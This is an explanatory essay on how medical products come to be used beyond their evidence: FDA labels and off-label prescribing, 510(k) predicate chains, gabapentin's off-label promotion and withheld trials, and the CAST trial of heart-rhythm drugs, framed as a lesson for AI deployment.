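# Off-label drugs, device clearances by comparison, and AI used beyond what it was tested for

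## What a medical approval covers and how its use widens

Regulators let companies sell medicines and medical devices based on evidence about particular uses, for example one illness in one kind of patient at one range of doses. Use usually widens from there, as doctors try an approved drug on a different disease and manufacturers get permission to sell a new device by showing that it resembles an old one. Validation is evidence that a product does what its maker claims for a stated use, in stated users and conditions. Validation drift is the growing gap between a product's validated uses and its actual uses. Developers and buyers of artificial intelligence (AI) also extend use beyond the evidence when they test a system on a narrow task and then deploy it widely, but medicine has been doing this for much longer and has records of the results. Many of those records come from the United States,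 where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which drugs and devices may go on sale.

### What the FDA certifies about a drug

Congress built the present system in stages. It banned false or misleading labels in 1906, required drugs to be safe in 1938, and required companies to show that their drugs worked in 1962, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a Congressional Research Service report. Today a drug application typically contains two or more well-controlled clinical trials, according to *Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010), a critique of device regulation from the consumer group Public Citizen. The FDA does not accept uncontrolled studies as the only proof that a drug works.

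The FDA approves a drug together with its label, which states the drug's indications, doses and warnings. An indication is the condition and patient group for which the FDA has authorised the drug. Whether a drug is considered safe also depends on the indication. According to *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, an FDA page for patients, a drug is safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use, even if it has side effects. A drug that causes hair loss can be safe for leukaemia and unsafe for acne.

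### Why doctors may leave the label and companies may not

Off-label use means using an authorised product for a purpose, patient group, dose or route that its label does not cover. A paediatrician who gives a child a drug that its maker tested only in adults is prescribing off-label, and so is a doctor who keeps a patient for years on a drug whose trial lasted eight weeks.

Off-label prescribing is lawful because the FDA regulates products and the companies that make them, while the states regulate doctors. Bodie explains that the federal drug act gives the agency no power over the practice of medicine. Outside a small group of drugs with special restrictions, a licensed physician may prescribe an approved drug for anything. Doctors also have medical reasons to prescribe off-label. Some patients have a disease that no approved drug treats or have already tried the approved options, and a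 company may decide that seeking approval for another use is not worth the cost of the trials. But the FDA has not weighed benefit against harm for the off-label use, and the right dose and the rate of side effects may be unknown.

A manufacturer has less freedom, because it may sell the drug only with the label that the FDA approved. If it promotes another use, it is offering the drug for a purpose whose evidence the agency has not reviewed. Several companies have paid large settlements over such promotion. One worry behind the rule is that once doctors have adopted a new use, manufacturers have little reason to pay for trials to show whether the drug works for that use, and they would have even less if they could advertise it. However, Congress allows companies to share some off-label information, and Pew Charitable Trusts (2017) reported that the FDA was asking the public when, if ever,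 companies should be able to promote off-label uses of drugs and devices.

### Three classes of device, three routes to market

For much of the twentieth century, a manufacturer could sell nearly any medical device without prior review. Congress ended that with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, under which the FDA sorts devices into three classes. The U.S. Code's *Classification of devices intended for human use* puts a device in class I if the general rules for all devices, such as those on registration and manufacturing practice, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. Class II devices also need special controls, such as performance standards or patient registries. Class III is for devices for which these controls are not enough and which sustain life, are substantially important in preventing ill health, or carry a potentially unreasonable risk of injury.

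A new device starts in class III, and its maker has three ways to bring it to market. The most demanding is premarket approval, which requires the company to show directly, usually with a clinical trial, that there is reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Even here, Hines and colleagues found the standard lower than for drugs, since a single study is the norm.

To get a 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the federal drug act, a company only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to a predicate, an earlier device already lawfully on the market. Shapiro (2014), in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*, a defence of the system, put its share at about 98% of the devices that need premarket review. In fiscal year 2006 the FDA took an average of 54 days to review a 510(k) submission and 283 days to review an application for premarket approval, and only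 10–15% of 510(k) submissions contained any clinical data. Between 2003 and 2007 about a fifth of class III devices, the high-risk class, also went through 510(k), because the FDA had not yet demanded full applications for certain types that predated the 1976 law. O'Reilly (2019), in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*, recalls from the negotiations over that law that the drafters meant the comparison as a temporary bridge.

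The De Novo route serves new kinds of low- or moderate-risk device that have no predicate. Once the FDA has classified such a device, later devices can cite it as their predicate. Congress created the route in 1997 for devices that the FDA had already refused to find equivalent, and since 2012 companies have been able to apply directly. Hines and colleagues describe the case of Neuronetics, which makes a magnetic brain stimulator for treating depression. The company first claimed equivalence to electroconvulsive therapy, which works by inducing a seizure. In its trial, patients on the real device did better than patients on a sham by 1.7 points on a 60-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.057) until the company excluded six patients in a later analysis (p = 0.038). The FDA rejected the claim of equivalence, then authorized the device by the De Novo route for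 a modified indication based on that analysis.

### How the FDA tests for substantial equivalence

The statutory definition dates from 1990, when Congress wrote existing FDA practice into law. In the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), the agency sets the test out for its reviewers as a sequence of decisions, which comes down to this:

1. Is the predicate lawfully on the market?
2. Does the new device have the same intended use, meaning the same general purpose? If not, it is not equivalent.
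3. Does it have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source? If so, it is equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, it is not equivalent.
5. If they do not, does the company's evidence show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market?

A device must go through premarket approval or De Novo review if it has no valid predicate, has a new intended use, or raises new questions of safety. If the FDA denies clearance only for lack of data, the company may apply again.

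The FDA gives the example of a knee implant that has a new coating and is compared with a predicate knee implant that has a different one. The intended use is the same, but the technology is different. Reviewers want to know whether the new coating is compatible with the body and whether it affects the implant's fixation. Both questions also apply to the old coating, so the new one raises no different questions, and the company goes on to supply data. It may use test methods from a hip implant that already has the new coating, though the FDA says methods from a heart implant might not be suitable.

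Clearance depends heavily on a device's intended use, which the FDA interprets broadly. For example, it counts tattoo removal as part of a surgical laser's general purpose of cutting, removing or vaporising soft tissue. A change in the disease or the patients creates a new intended use only if it could affect safety or effectiveness in a way that reviewers cannot assess by comparison. Reviewers seldom find a new intended use, and such findings account for about 10% of refusals. A company may not base its comparison on the intended use of one device and the technology of another with a different use, an arrangement known as a split predicate.

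### From a drug screen to a cancer test in two steps

Each new device is compared only with its predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison. In predicate creep, a chain of small, accepted differences leads to a device very unlike the first one. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, traced the ancestry of a surgical robot, the da Vinci Si, and found a network of 50 distinct devices under 15 FDA product codes, including those for surgical gauze and operating tables.

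A network that size is hard to follow. Hines and colleagues found a chain of only three devices that makes the mechanism plain.

| Device and year of clearance | Sample | Reference data | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, 1995 | Urine or serum | Library of known drug spectra | Drugs present |
| BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software, 2005 | Serum or plasma | Antibody results from over 1,400 samples | Possible autoimmune diseases |
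| Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, 2008 | Frozen tumour tissue | RNA patterns of 15 tumour types | Similarity to each type |

Bio-Rad argued in its summary to the FDA, *BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software* (2005), that its autoimmune software did the same job as the Remedi drug screen. Both ran on a computer, held a stored set of reference results, and associated a patient's data "with the current condition of the patient". Bio-Rad filed the software under the classification for amphetamine tests.

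Three years later Pathwork Diagnostics named Bio-Rad's program as the predicate for its tumour test. The FDA's decision summary, transcribed by the consultancy Innolitics, lists two similarities: both devices compare a patient's result with known patterns, and both use a data-driven algorithm. It also lists six differences, including the disease, the type of sample, the algorithm and the form of the answer. The agency cleared the test on 30 July 2008, and its *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2008) lists the test under the amphetamine regulation too, with toxicology as the medical specialty.

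Hines and colleagues conclude that a screen for illicit drugs opened the way for a cancer test simply because both match samples against a database. This is right about the legal route, but the cancer test was also tested directly. Four laboratories ran it on 545 tumour specimens, and the result agreed with the existing diagnosis in 89.4% of them. None of this evidence came from the drug screen, since detecting amphetamines in urine is irrelevant to measuring RNA in a tumour. The link to the drug screen gave the cancer test only legal standing, in the form of a place in class II and a comparative review instead of an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness.

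The evidence was also narrow. All 545 tumours already had a diagnosis, because the study needed something to check the answers against. The software was also run on 143 tumours of types outside the 15 the test covers, and it wrongly matched 122 of them to one of the 15. It classed 43 of the 49 endometrial cancers as ovarian. The FDA cleared the test with limitations, and the label excludes tumours whose origin doctors cannot establish by existing methods, which are the ones for which a doctor would most want such a test. Hines and colleagues miss this exclusion and describe the product as a test for tumours of unknown origin. The day after the clearance, in *FDA Clears Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test for Hard-to-Identify Tumors*, Pathwork Diagnostics announced clearance for "determining the origin of uncertain tumors" and estimated that up to 200,000 new patients a year might have one. The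 announcement does not flatly contradict the label, because later examinations may establish the origin of a tumour that is uncertain after the first, but a doctor who read only the announcement could easily miss the exclusion.

### Validation belongs to a use

Pathwork's study is evidence that its test usually agrees with pathologists about tumours they can diagnose, but not that the test is right about tumours they cannot. Because the product is the same in both cases, the validation must apply to a particular use and not to the product itself. Under the U.S. Code, the FDA similarly judges a device's safety and effectiveness for the people its maker intends it for and under the conditions of use on its label.

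The theory behind the principle comes from educational and psychological testing. The psychologist Samuel Messick, in his 1989 chapter *Validity*, argued that people validate the inferences they draw from test scores and the actions they base on them. The 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations issue jointly, similarly defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of scores for proposed uses. For example, evidence that an arithmetic test reliably picks out pupils who need extra lessons is not evidence that it picks out good accountants.

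Read literally, the principle seems to make every new patient a new use, so that nobody could learn from past experience. Michael Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a way to avoid this. Whoever proposes a use should write down the chain of inferences behind it: from a performance to a score, from the score to performance on similar tasks, from there to performance outside the test, and on to a decision. Each inference needs its own support, and when the use changes, some still hold while others need new evidence. In the FDA's knee example, the methods for testing a coating carry over from the hip because contact with the body lasts as long and the same mechanical tests apply. With the Pathwork test, the inference from tissue to measurement holds up fairly well whatever the purpose. When four laboratories processed samples of the same tumours, their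 gene readings correlated at 0.84 to 0.90. The inference from diagnosable tumours to undiagnosable ones has no comparable support.

Medical products come to be used beyond the evidence for them in two ways, which differ in who decides. In off-label use, the drug and its label stay the same, and individual doctors decide to prescribe it for a use the label doesn't cover, without needing approval beforehand. In 510(k) clearance, a company applies, and the regulator decides once for everybody that the new device is similar enough to an old one. The drift is harder to see with 510(k) clearance. A doctor can find out that a prescription is off-label by reading the label, but a doctor using the third device in a chain of clearances may be following its label exactly, and would have to look up its predicates, the earlier devices in the chain, to learn how little they had in common.

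A device can be cleared by comparison and then used beyond what it was cleared for. FDA reviewers must take a device's intended use from the company's proposed labelling, but if they think it reasonably likely that people will use the device for something else, and that this could cause harm, the FDA can require a statement about that use in the label. The FDA cleared Pathwork's test by comparison, but "with limitations", because it expected some doctors to use it beyond its intended use.

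## Gabapentin and the extent of off-label prescribing

Most prescriptions for gabapentin, an epilepsy drug first sold as Neurontin, have been off-label for more than twenty years. This off-label use is unusually well documented because two lawsuits made thousands of pages of the maker's internal papers public.

### From epilepsy add-on to general remedy

The FDA approved gabapentin in December 1993 for use alongside other seizure drugs in adults with epilepsy. Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert, began selling it two months later. According to the Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million to Resolve Criminal & Civil Health Care* (2004), the company then promoted it for bipolar disorder, several kinds of pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder, restless legs and the nerve disease ALS. It also promoted gabapentin as the sole treatment for epilepsy, a use the FDA had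 specifically rejected. It kept promoting the drug for bipolar disorder even though patients in a trial had done as well or better on a placebo.

The doctor's judgement is the main safeguard for patients in off-label prescribing, and Warner-Lambert tried to influence it directly. The company sent out "medical liaisons" who often posed as scientific experts. It paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" at which they did little consulting, with trips to Hawaii, Florida and the 1996 Olympics. It paid other doctors to let sales representatives sit in on appointments and advise on treatment. Once, when a speaker at a supposedly independent teaching event planned unfavourable remarks, the company planted people in the audience to ask questions that brought out the drug's benefits.

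David Franklin, a former medical liaison, sued on the government's behalf under a law that gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert, which Pfizer had bought in 2000, agreed to plead guilty to two criminal counts and pay $430 million, made up of a $240 million criminal fine, $152 million for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for poor patients, and $38 million for harm to consumers. About 90% of Neurontin prescriptions were off-label, and the drug had brought Pfizer $2.7 billion in the previous year, according to KFF Health News' *Pfizer Formally Pleads Guilty to Fraud in Whistleblower Lawsuit*, so the settlement equalled about two months of sales.

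### Twenty-one trials and what became of them

Soon after the first approval, the company commissioned "marketing assessments" of possible new uses. Vedula, Goldman and colleagues (2012) examined these, along with other company papers, in *Implementation of a publication strategy in the context of reporting biases*, which drew on more than 20,000 pages. For each use, the assessors compared an "indication strategy", in which the company would run trials to win FDA approval, with a "publication strategy", in which it would run trials, spread the results through medical journals and leave doctors to act on them. They recommended the publication strategy for bipolar disorder, migraine and neuropathic pain (pain from damaged nerves), with results to be published "if positive".

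The company sponsored 21 trials of four off-label uses, and Vedula and colleagues found published reports of 13. All six trials in nociceptive pain, which is pain from injured tissue, stayed unpublished, as did one in migraine and one in neuropathic pain.

Members of the same team had already compared 12 of the published trials with their protocols in a 2009 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A trial's protocol specifies in advance its primary outcome, the main measurement used to judge the result. The Pharma Letter's *Pfizer disputes NEJM findings of skewing data on Neurontin* reports that the protocols listed 21 primary outcomes, of which the journal articles omitted six and demoted four to secondary outcomes. It also reports that the journal articles listed 28 primary outcomes, 12 of them new, and that the primary outcome had changed in five of the eight published trials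 with statistically significant results in the drug's favour.

Such changes weaken the evidence because they make false positives more likely. A researcher who tests a useless drug on one outcome has a 5% chance of a statistically significant result. With ten independent outcomes, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The risk stays at 5% only if the researcher names the primary outcome beforehand.

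Marketing staff also influenced when results came out. One trial gave 325 patients with painful diabetic nerve damage either a placebo or one of three doses of gabapentin, and by February 2000 the company knew that the drug had shown no significant benefit on the primary outcome. Staff held the paper back so that two favourable studies could appear first. A senior marketing manager wrote that the marketing side was "not interested at all in having this paper published because it is negative". The result appeared in 2003, inside a pooled review of five company trials that claimed an overall benefit in neuropathic pain. The published review did not mention the medical writing firm that had drafted it. The company also knew by September 2001 that a Scandinavian trial in patients with nerve injuries had failed on its primary outcome, but the full report did not appear until August 2008.

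Vedula, Li and Dickersin (2013), in *Differences in Reporting of Analyses in Internal Company Documents*, found that the published number of randomised patients differed from the number in the company's report in three of ten trials. One of the three publications was a conference abstract with preliminary results, which explains the difference. Another, a journal article on a bipolar trial, gave 25 patients, while the company's report gave 42.

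Pfizer denied trying to mislead doctors and, according to ABC News' *Trial Data on Anti-Seizure Drug Might Have Been Manipulated*, pointed out that the 2009 analysis grew out of a report written for litigation. Kay Dickersin, the team's senior author, had been an expert witness for the plaintiffs, whose lawyers donated the money for her work to her university. Gordh, Jensen and Kalso (2010), who had run the Scandinavian trial, strongly disagreed in *Reporting of Trials of Gabapentin* that it was an example of a changed primary outcome. Disputes like theirs could lower the count of altered trials, but they have no bearing on the emails about timing or the eight trials that the company never published.

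### Fifty-nine million prescriptions a year

The FDA later approved gabapentin as an add-on for children with epilepsy (2000) and for postherpetic neuralgia, the nerve pain that can follow shingles (2002). Most of the growth in prescribing since then has been for other uses. HealthDay's *Rate of gabapentin prescribing increasing since 2010* (2025), summarising a study by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that retail pharmacies dispensed 24.2 million gabapentin prescriptions in 2010 and 58.9 million in 2024, when 15.5 million people received the drug. Gabapentin rose from the tenth most prescribed medicine in 2017 to the fifth in 2024, according to Drug Topics' *Gabapentin Rises to Fifth Most Prescribed Medication in Community Pharmacy* (2025). Estimates of the off-label share run as high as 95%, according to Hesling and Boos's *Gabapentin and Dementia*, a review for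 spine specialists. The illegal promotion had ended years before this growth began, so a use can keep spreading among doctors after the company that started it stops promoting it.

The new uses also brought new kinds of patient, who faced risks that the epilepsy trials had not been designed to find. In December 2019 the FDA (2019) warned that gabapentin and its close relative pregabalin can dangerously slow breathing in people who also take opioids, have lung disease or are elderly. The agency had received 49 reports of this over about five years, 15 involving gabapentin and 34 involving pregabalin. Twelve of the patients died, all with at least one risk factor. Because reporting is voluntary, these figures cannot show how common the problem is. The FDA also cited a study of more than 11,000 joint-replacement patients, in which those who took more than 300 mg of gabapentin before surgery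 had 47% to 60% higher odds of slowed breathing afterwards, depending on the type of anaesthesia. The agency ordered manufacturers to run trials of gabapentin's potential for abuse, which nobody had formally assessed during the drug's development in the 1980s and early 1990s.

Doctors have kept combining these drugs with opioids. Among US patients on long-term opioids, the share who also received a gabapentinoid rose from 47% in 2015 to 58.7% in 2023, according to RheumNow's *Opioids Down, Gabapentins Up* (2026). In January 2026 the British medicines regulator announced that gabapentinoid packaging would carry the words "may cause addiction, dependence and withdrawal reactions", according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Addiction warnings on opioid and z-drug packaging to be strengthened* (2026). The United States does not control gabapentin federally, but several states do. Michigan controlled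 it from 2019 until May 2024, and dispensing rose after the state lifted the control, according to Psychiatric News' *Descheduling Gabapentin Linked to Increased Dispensing* (2026).

The evidence on dementia is weaker. Hesling and Boos describe two large cohort studies in which gabapentin users developed dementia more often, by 1.0 and 1.5 percentage points, and other studies that found no increase. These studies cannot fully adjust for the differences between people who take a drug for chronic pain and those who do not.

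### Why one more trial may not pay

A simple sum shows how far off-label prescribing weakens a maker's reason to run trials. Suppose a new use would earn M in profit if doctors prescribed the drug to every suitable patient, and off-label prescribing already brings in a share s of that. A trial costs C and succeeds with probability p. Success lets the company advertise and win the remaining (1 − s)M. Failure leads a fraction d of current prescribers to stop, which loses dsM. The expected gain is then

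p(1 − s)M − (1 − p)dsM − C.

In an invented but plausible example, a new use for a drug is worth $1 billion in profit, and a trial of that use costs $100 million and has an even chance of success. If no doctor yet prescribes the drug for that use, the company can expect to gain $400 million by running the trial. If off-label prescribing already brings in 80% of the possible profit, and half the prescribers would stop after a failed trial, the company can expect to lose $200 million by running it.

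If the company can hide a failure, d falls to almost nothing. It can also run smaller and cheaper trials, since journals require less than the FDA does. That explains why Parke-Davis sponsored 21 trials of unapproved uses even though it seems to have had no incentive to run any. The trials were useful as marketing so long as the company could choose which ones doctors saw. Since 2007, US law has required sponsors to register most trials of this kind and post their results, which makes it harder to be selective.

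Gabapentin's patent expiry and a planned successor drug also made approval less valuable to Warner-Lambert. In July 1996 the company's assessors advised against seeking approval for migraine because the application would be filed close to the expiry date. According to the Department of Justice, the company also feared that approval for non-epilepsy uses would help generic gabapentin compete with the successor.

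A company can gain from running a trial, because approval lets it advertise the use openly. Pfizer obtained approval for postherpetic neuralgia when gabapentin was already selling heavily off-label. The incentive is weakest for an old drug with many generic makers, because the company that paid for the trial would share the benefit with all the others.

### Promotion as a crime and as free speech

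Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty under a rule that covers off-label promotion indirectly. The federal drug act requires a drug to carry adequate directions for the uses its maker intends, and a sales pitch is evidence of that intent. If the maker promotes a use for which the label gives no directions, the drug is misbranded, and selling it is an offence.

Companies and their employees have challenged this rule as a restriction on speech. A jury convicted Alfred Caronia, who sold the narcolepsy drug Xyrem, after he recommended it for other conditions to a doctor secretly working with investigators. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court in New York overturned the conviction by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that doctors may lawfully prescribe off-label, so keeping truthful information about such uses from them does little for public health. The dissenting judge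 argued that companies free to promote unapproved uses would have little reason to seek approval for them. The ruling binds only courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, and it does not protect false or misleading claims.

In *Amarin v. FDA* (2015), a federal trial judge in New York extended the principle from salesmen to a company that sued before promoting an unapproved use. Amarin sold Vascepa, a purified fish-oil drug that the FDA had approved for people with extremely high triglycerides, a type of blood fat. A trial had shown that the drug also lowered triglycerides in people with less extreme levels, but the FDA refused to approve that use because other drugs that lowered triglycerides had failed to prevent heart attacks. The judge ruled that Amarin could tell doctors about the result as long as its statements were truthful and not misleading, and the parties later settled. Amarin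 was already running a trial of more than 8,000 patients to see whether Vascepa prevented heart attacks and strokes. Amarin reported a reduction in 2018, and the FDA widened the approval in 2019, though critics argue that the mineral oil in the placebo may have harmed the comparison group. A company's expected gain from a trial is highest when, like Amarin, it has a small approved market and needs a larger one.

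Gabapentin shows why it is hard to judge whether off-label promotion is truthful. *Caronia* would not protect Warner-Lambert's false statements. But a representative who gave a doctor accurate copies of only the favourable articles might have told no lie, even though the company kept eight trials in its files. To judge whether the articles misled, a court would need to know what the company had left out.

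In January 2025, the FDA gave companies somewhat more room in its guidance on what they may send to doctors about unapproved uses. If a company follows the recommendations, the agency does not intend to use the communication on its own as evidence of a new intended use, according to *FDA finalizes guidance on off-label communications* (2025) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. The FDA also does not expect companies to submit the material when they first share it. The law firm Latham & Watkins called the policy a suggested safe harbour in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Communications of Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses* (2025). Another law firm, King & Spalding, judged in *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Scientific Information on Unapproved Uses (SIUU)* (2025) that the guidance further widened what companies may send unprompted, compared with a 2023 draft. The guidance was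 not yet in force when it was released because the White House budget office still had to approve its paperwork requirements, according to Mondaq's *FDA finalizes guidance on communication of unapproved uses* (2025).

### How typical gabapentin is

Off-label prescribing is common, though few drugs are prescribed off-label as often as gabapentin. In *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, Radley and colleagues (2006) used a nationally representative US survey from 2001 to compare the diagnoses recorded for 160 commonly prescribed drugs with their FDA labels, and rated the scientific support for off-label uses. About 21% of use was off-label, and 73% of that off-label use, or roughly 15% of all use, had little or no scientific support. Gabapentin had the highest off-label share of any drug in the sample, at 83%.

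Eguale and colleagues (2012), in *Drug, Patient, and Physician Characteristics Associated With Off-label Prescribing in Primary Care*, had better data on doctors' reasons. They studied about 253,000 prescriptions from 113 family doctors in Quebec, whose electronic system required them to enter the reason for each one. Only 11% were off-label, and 79% of those lacked strong evidence, so about 9% of all prescriptions were both off-label and poorly supported. The lower total may reflect differences in the two countries' labels and drug lists as well as in prescribing. The two studies nearly agree on the share of off-label prescriptions that lacked strong evidence.

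A later Quebec study, *Off-label indications for antidepressants in primary care* (Wong et al., 2017), found that 29% of about 107,000 antidepressant prescriptions were off-label. Strong evidence supported the drug for the condition in 16% of the off-label prescriptions. In another 40%, the drug lacked strong evidence for the condition, but another drug in the same class had it. Doctors who prescribe on that basis are reasoning from a similar product, as a device company does when it names a predicate, except that no regulator examines the comparison.

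In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale and colleagues used the same Quebec records to study whether off-label use harms patients. They followed 46,000 patients and counted the side effects that doctors had recorded as a reason for stopping or changing a drug. The rate was 12.5 per 10,000 person-months for on-label use and 19.7 for off-label use. Most of the difference came from poorly supported uses, which had a rate of 21.7. Off-label uses with strong evidence had a rate of 13.2, which was not statistically different from the on-label rate. Risk therefore appeared to depend more on the strength of the evidence than on the label, though the study was observational and doctors may prescribe off-label more often to patients who are already hard to treat.

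Trazodone, like gabapentin, is mostly prescribed off-label, but it got there without a promotion scandal. The FDA approved it for depression in 1981. *Off-Label Policy Through the Lens of Trazodone Usage and Spending* (2025) estimates from a national household survey that Americans filled about 24 million trazodone prescriptions in 2019, at least 85% of them off-label and mainly for insomnia, where the benefit is uncertain. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine's 2017 guideline advises against the drug for insomnia, though it grades that advice as weak. Total spending was $294 million, or about $12 a prescription, and health plans paid almost the same whether the use was on or off the label, so a manufacturer has little to gain from proving that the drug works for sleep.

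### "No strong evidence" and "does not work"

The 73% or 79% of off-label use found to lack strong support includes uses that researchers have tested and found useless as well as uses they have barely tested, so neither figure is a failure rate for the treatments. Gabapentin has uses of both kinds, and Hesling and Boos give the figures for several of its uses.

| Use of gabapentin | US status | Result in placebo-controlled trials |
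|---|---|---|
| Nerve pain after shingles | Approved | At least half the pain relieved in 32% on the drug, 17% on placebo |
| Nerve pain from diabetes | Off-label | At least half the pain relieved in 38% on the drug, 23% on placebo |
| Fibromyalgia (widespread chronic pain) | Off-label | One trial of 150 people: at least 30% of the pain relieved in 49% on the drug, 31% on placebo |
| Low back pain | Off-label | Three pooled trials: average difference in pain score 0.0 (95% interval −0.3 to 0.3) |

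The diabetic and shingles results are almost identical, so the evidence doesn't support the label's distinction between the two uses. For both, about seven patients must take the drug for one to gain that much relief. Nobody knows whether it works for fibromyalgia. The one trial looks promising, but reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. The drug fails most clearly for back pain. Patients usually rate pain from 0 to 10, so an interval that narrow around zero leaves little room for a useful average effect. Some patients may still benefit, as Hesling and Boos allow, perhaps because the drug helps them sleep.

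Uncertainty about a drug's benefit matters more when its harms are well established. In trials of gabapentin for nerve pain, 63% of patients taking it had at least one side effect, compared with 49% on placebo, and it made about one extra patient dizzy for every eight who took it. People with diabetic nerve pain take these risks for a fair chance of relief, but for people with back pain the average benefit is zero.

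### Where off-label use is the standard of care

In some fields, prescribing only what the label covers would be bad medicine. Children's medicine is one, because so many labels rest on trials in adults. The American Academy of Pediatrics, in *Off-Label Use of Drugs in Children* (2014), holds that off-label prescribing is neither improper nor experimental when sound evidence or expert judgement supports it. In cancer, a drug approved for one tumour may act on another, and patients may not live long enough to see it approved for theirs. Since 1993 US law has required Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to pay for off-label cancer treatments that recognised drug reference works support, which puts a partial outside check on this use. Many rare diseases have too few patients for the usual trials, and no company may ever apply for approval.

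Off-label use can also lead to a discovery. In 2008 French doctors reported that propranolol, an old heart drug, had shrunk haemangiomas, growths of blood vessels that can threaten an infant's sight or breathing. Other doctors took up the treatment. A company then tested a children's version in 460 infants, and after six months the growth had gone or almost gone in 60% of those on the best regimen, compared with 4% of those on placebo. The FDA approved the children's version in 2014.

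Congress has tried to make such trials profitable. Since 1997, a company that tests a drug in children at the FDA's request can earn six more months without generic competition, whether or not the drug works. Those months can be worth more than the sales the company would lose if the trial failed. Most off-label uses in adults carry no comparable reward, so public funders have had to pay for some of the most important trials, including those of heart-rhythm drugs after heart attacks and of the cancer drug bevacizumab in eye disease.

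## Two off-label uses put to trial: heart-rhythm drugs and bevacizumab

The US National Institutes of Health paid for large trials of two off-label uses that many doctors had already adopted for sensible biological reasons. In the first, drugs that steady the heart's rhythm more than doubled the death rate among people who had survived a heart attack. In the second, the cancer drug bevacizumab, injected into the eye, preserved sight about as well as an approved drug that cost forty times as much.

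### Extra heartbeats and sudden death

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, often without feeling them. By the early 1980s researchers had shown that survivors with frequent extra beats were more likely to die suddenly, usually because the ventricles fell into a chaotic rhythm. Encainide and flecainide block the sodium channels that carry the heart's electrical signal. In a pilot study of about 500 patients, each drug suppressed the extra beats in roughly four out of five people who took it, compared with fewer than two in five on placebo. Doctors reasoned that the drugs should therefore prevent sudden death.

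According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, the FDA approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can kill. It approved encainide the following year. Labels at the time also allowed treatment of some milder rhythm disturbances that caused symptoms. Neither drug was approved to prolong life in people who felt well, and nobody had tested whether either one did.

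Doctors prescribed the drugs well beyond this. *Preventing Sudden Death And The Use Of Prophylactic Implanted Defibrillators* describes clinicians as optimistic about a "chemoprophylaxis" of sudden death, a preventive drug for large groups of patients at relatively low risk. Estimates from the time put the number of Americans on the two drugs in the low hundreds of thousands, but no national record shows how many of them had symptoms, so the off-label share is unknown.

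### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 and enrolled patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The drugs' labels did not clearly cover these patients. According to *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias*, the trial excluded anyone with long or fast runs of abnormal beats, the people for whom doctors had the best reason to use the drugs.

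Doctors first gave each patient one or more of the drugs openly, and in about three-quarters of cases found one that suppressed the extra beats. Only these patients entered the main trial, where they were randomly assigned to stay on that drug or switch to an identical-looking placebo. The planners were so confident the drugs would help that they first specified a statistical test for benefit alone.

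In April 1989, after an average of ten months' follow-up, the investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide arms.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* gives the relative risks as 3.6 for death from a disturbed heart rhythm and 2.5 for death from any cause. These match the investigators' first report, in August 1989, but the complete counts in the table give about 2.6 and 2.4.

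Patients on the drugs had no more non-fatal rhythm problems, fainting, heart failure or repeat heart attacks than those on placebo. A cardiologist with twenty such patients would have seen clean heart tracings, few complaints and perhaps one extra death in a group where some deaths were expected anyway. Detecting the harm required comparing hundreds of patients.

The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, in a second trial. They stopped that trial too, because more patients died or had a cardiac arrest on the drug, many within the first two weeks.

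Nobody knows how many people encainide and flecainide killed outside the trial. In CAST, the drugs led to 4.8 extra deaths per 100 patients over ten months, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.5 to 7.2. If 200,000 people at the same risk had taken them for ten months, that interval implies between about 5,000 and 14,000 extra deaths. *Deadly Medicine* (1995), by the journalist Thomas Moore, put the American toll in the tens of thousands, and writers often quote 50,000. Reaching 50,000 would take about a million ten-month courses at CAST's level of risk, or similar harm from other drugs of the same class. Many people who took the drugs probably had healthier hearts than the CAST patients and ran less risk. But CAST could also understate the danger, since it randomised only people who had already survived their first weeks on the drug.

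### Why suppressing the beats did not save lives

The number of extra beats was a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. Doctors use surrogates because they respond quickly and in nearly everyone, whereas deaths are rare and slow to accumulate. A surrogate can mislead even when a drug improves it. Write the drug's effect on the risk of death as

change in risk = γ − βR,

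where R is the reduction in extra beats, β is the risk of death that each extra beat itself causes, and γ is the risk that the drug adds by any other route. Heart monitors had measured R, and it was large. The studies of heart attack survivors had shown only that extra beats and death went together, which would also happen if both came from badly damaged heart muscle, so β might have been close to zero. Nobody had measured γ in these patients.

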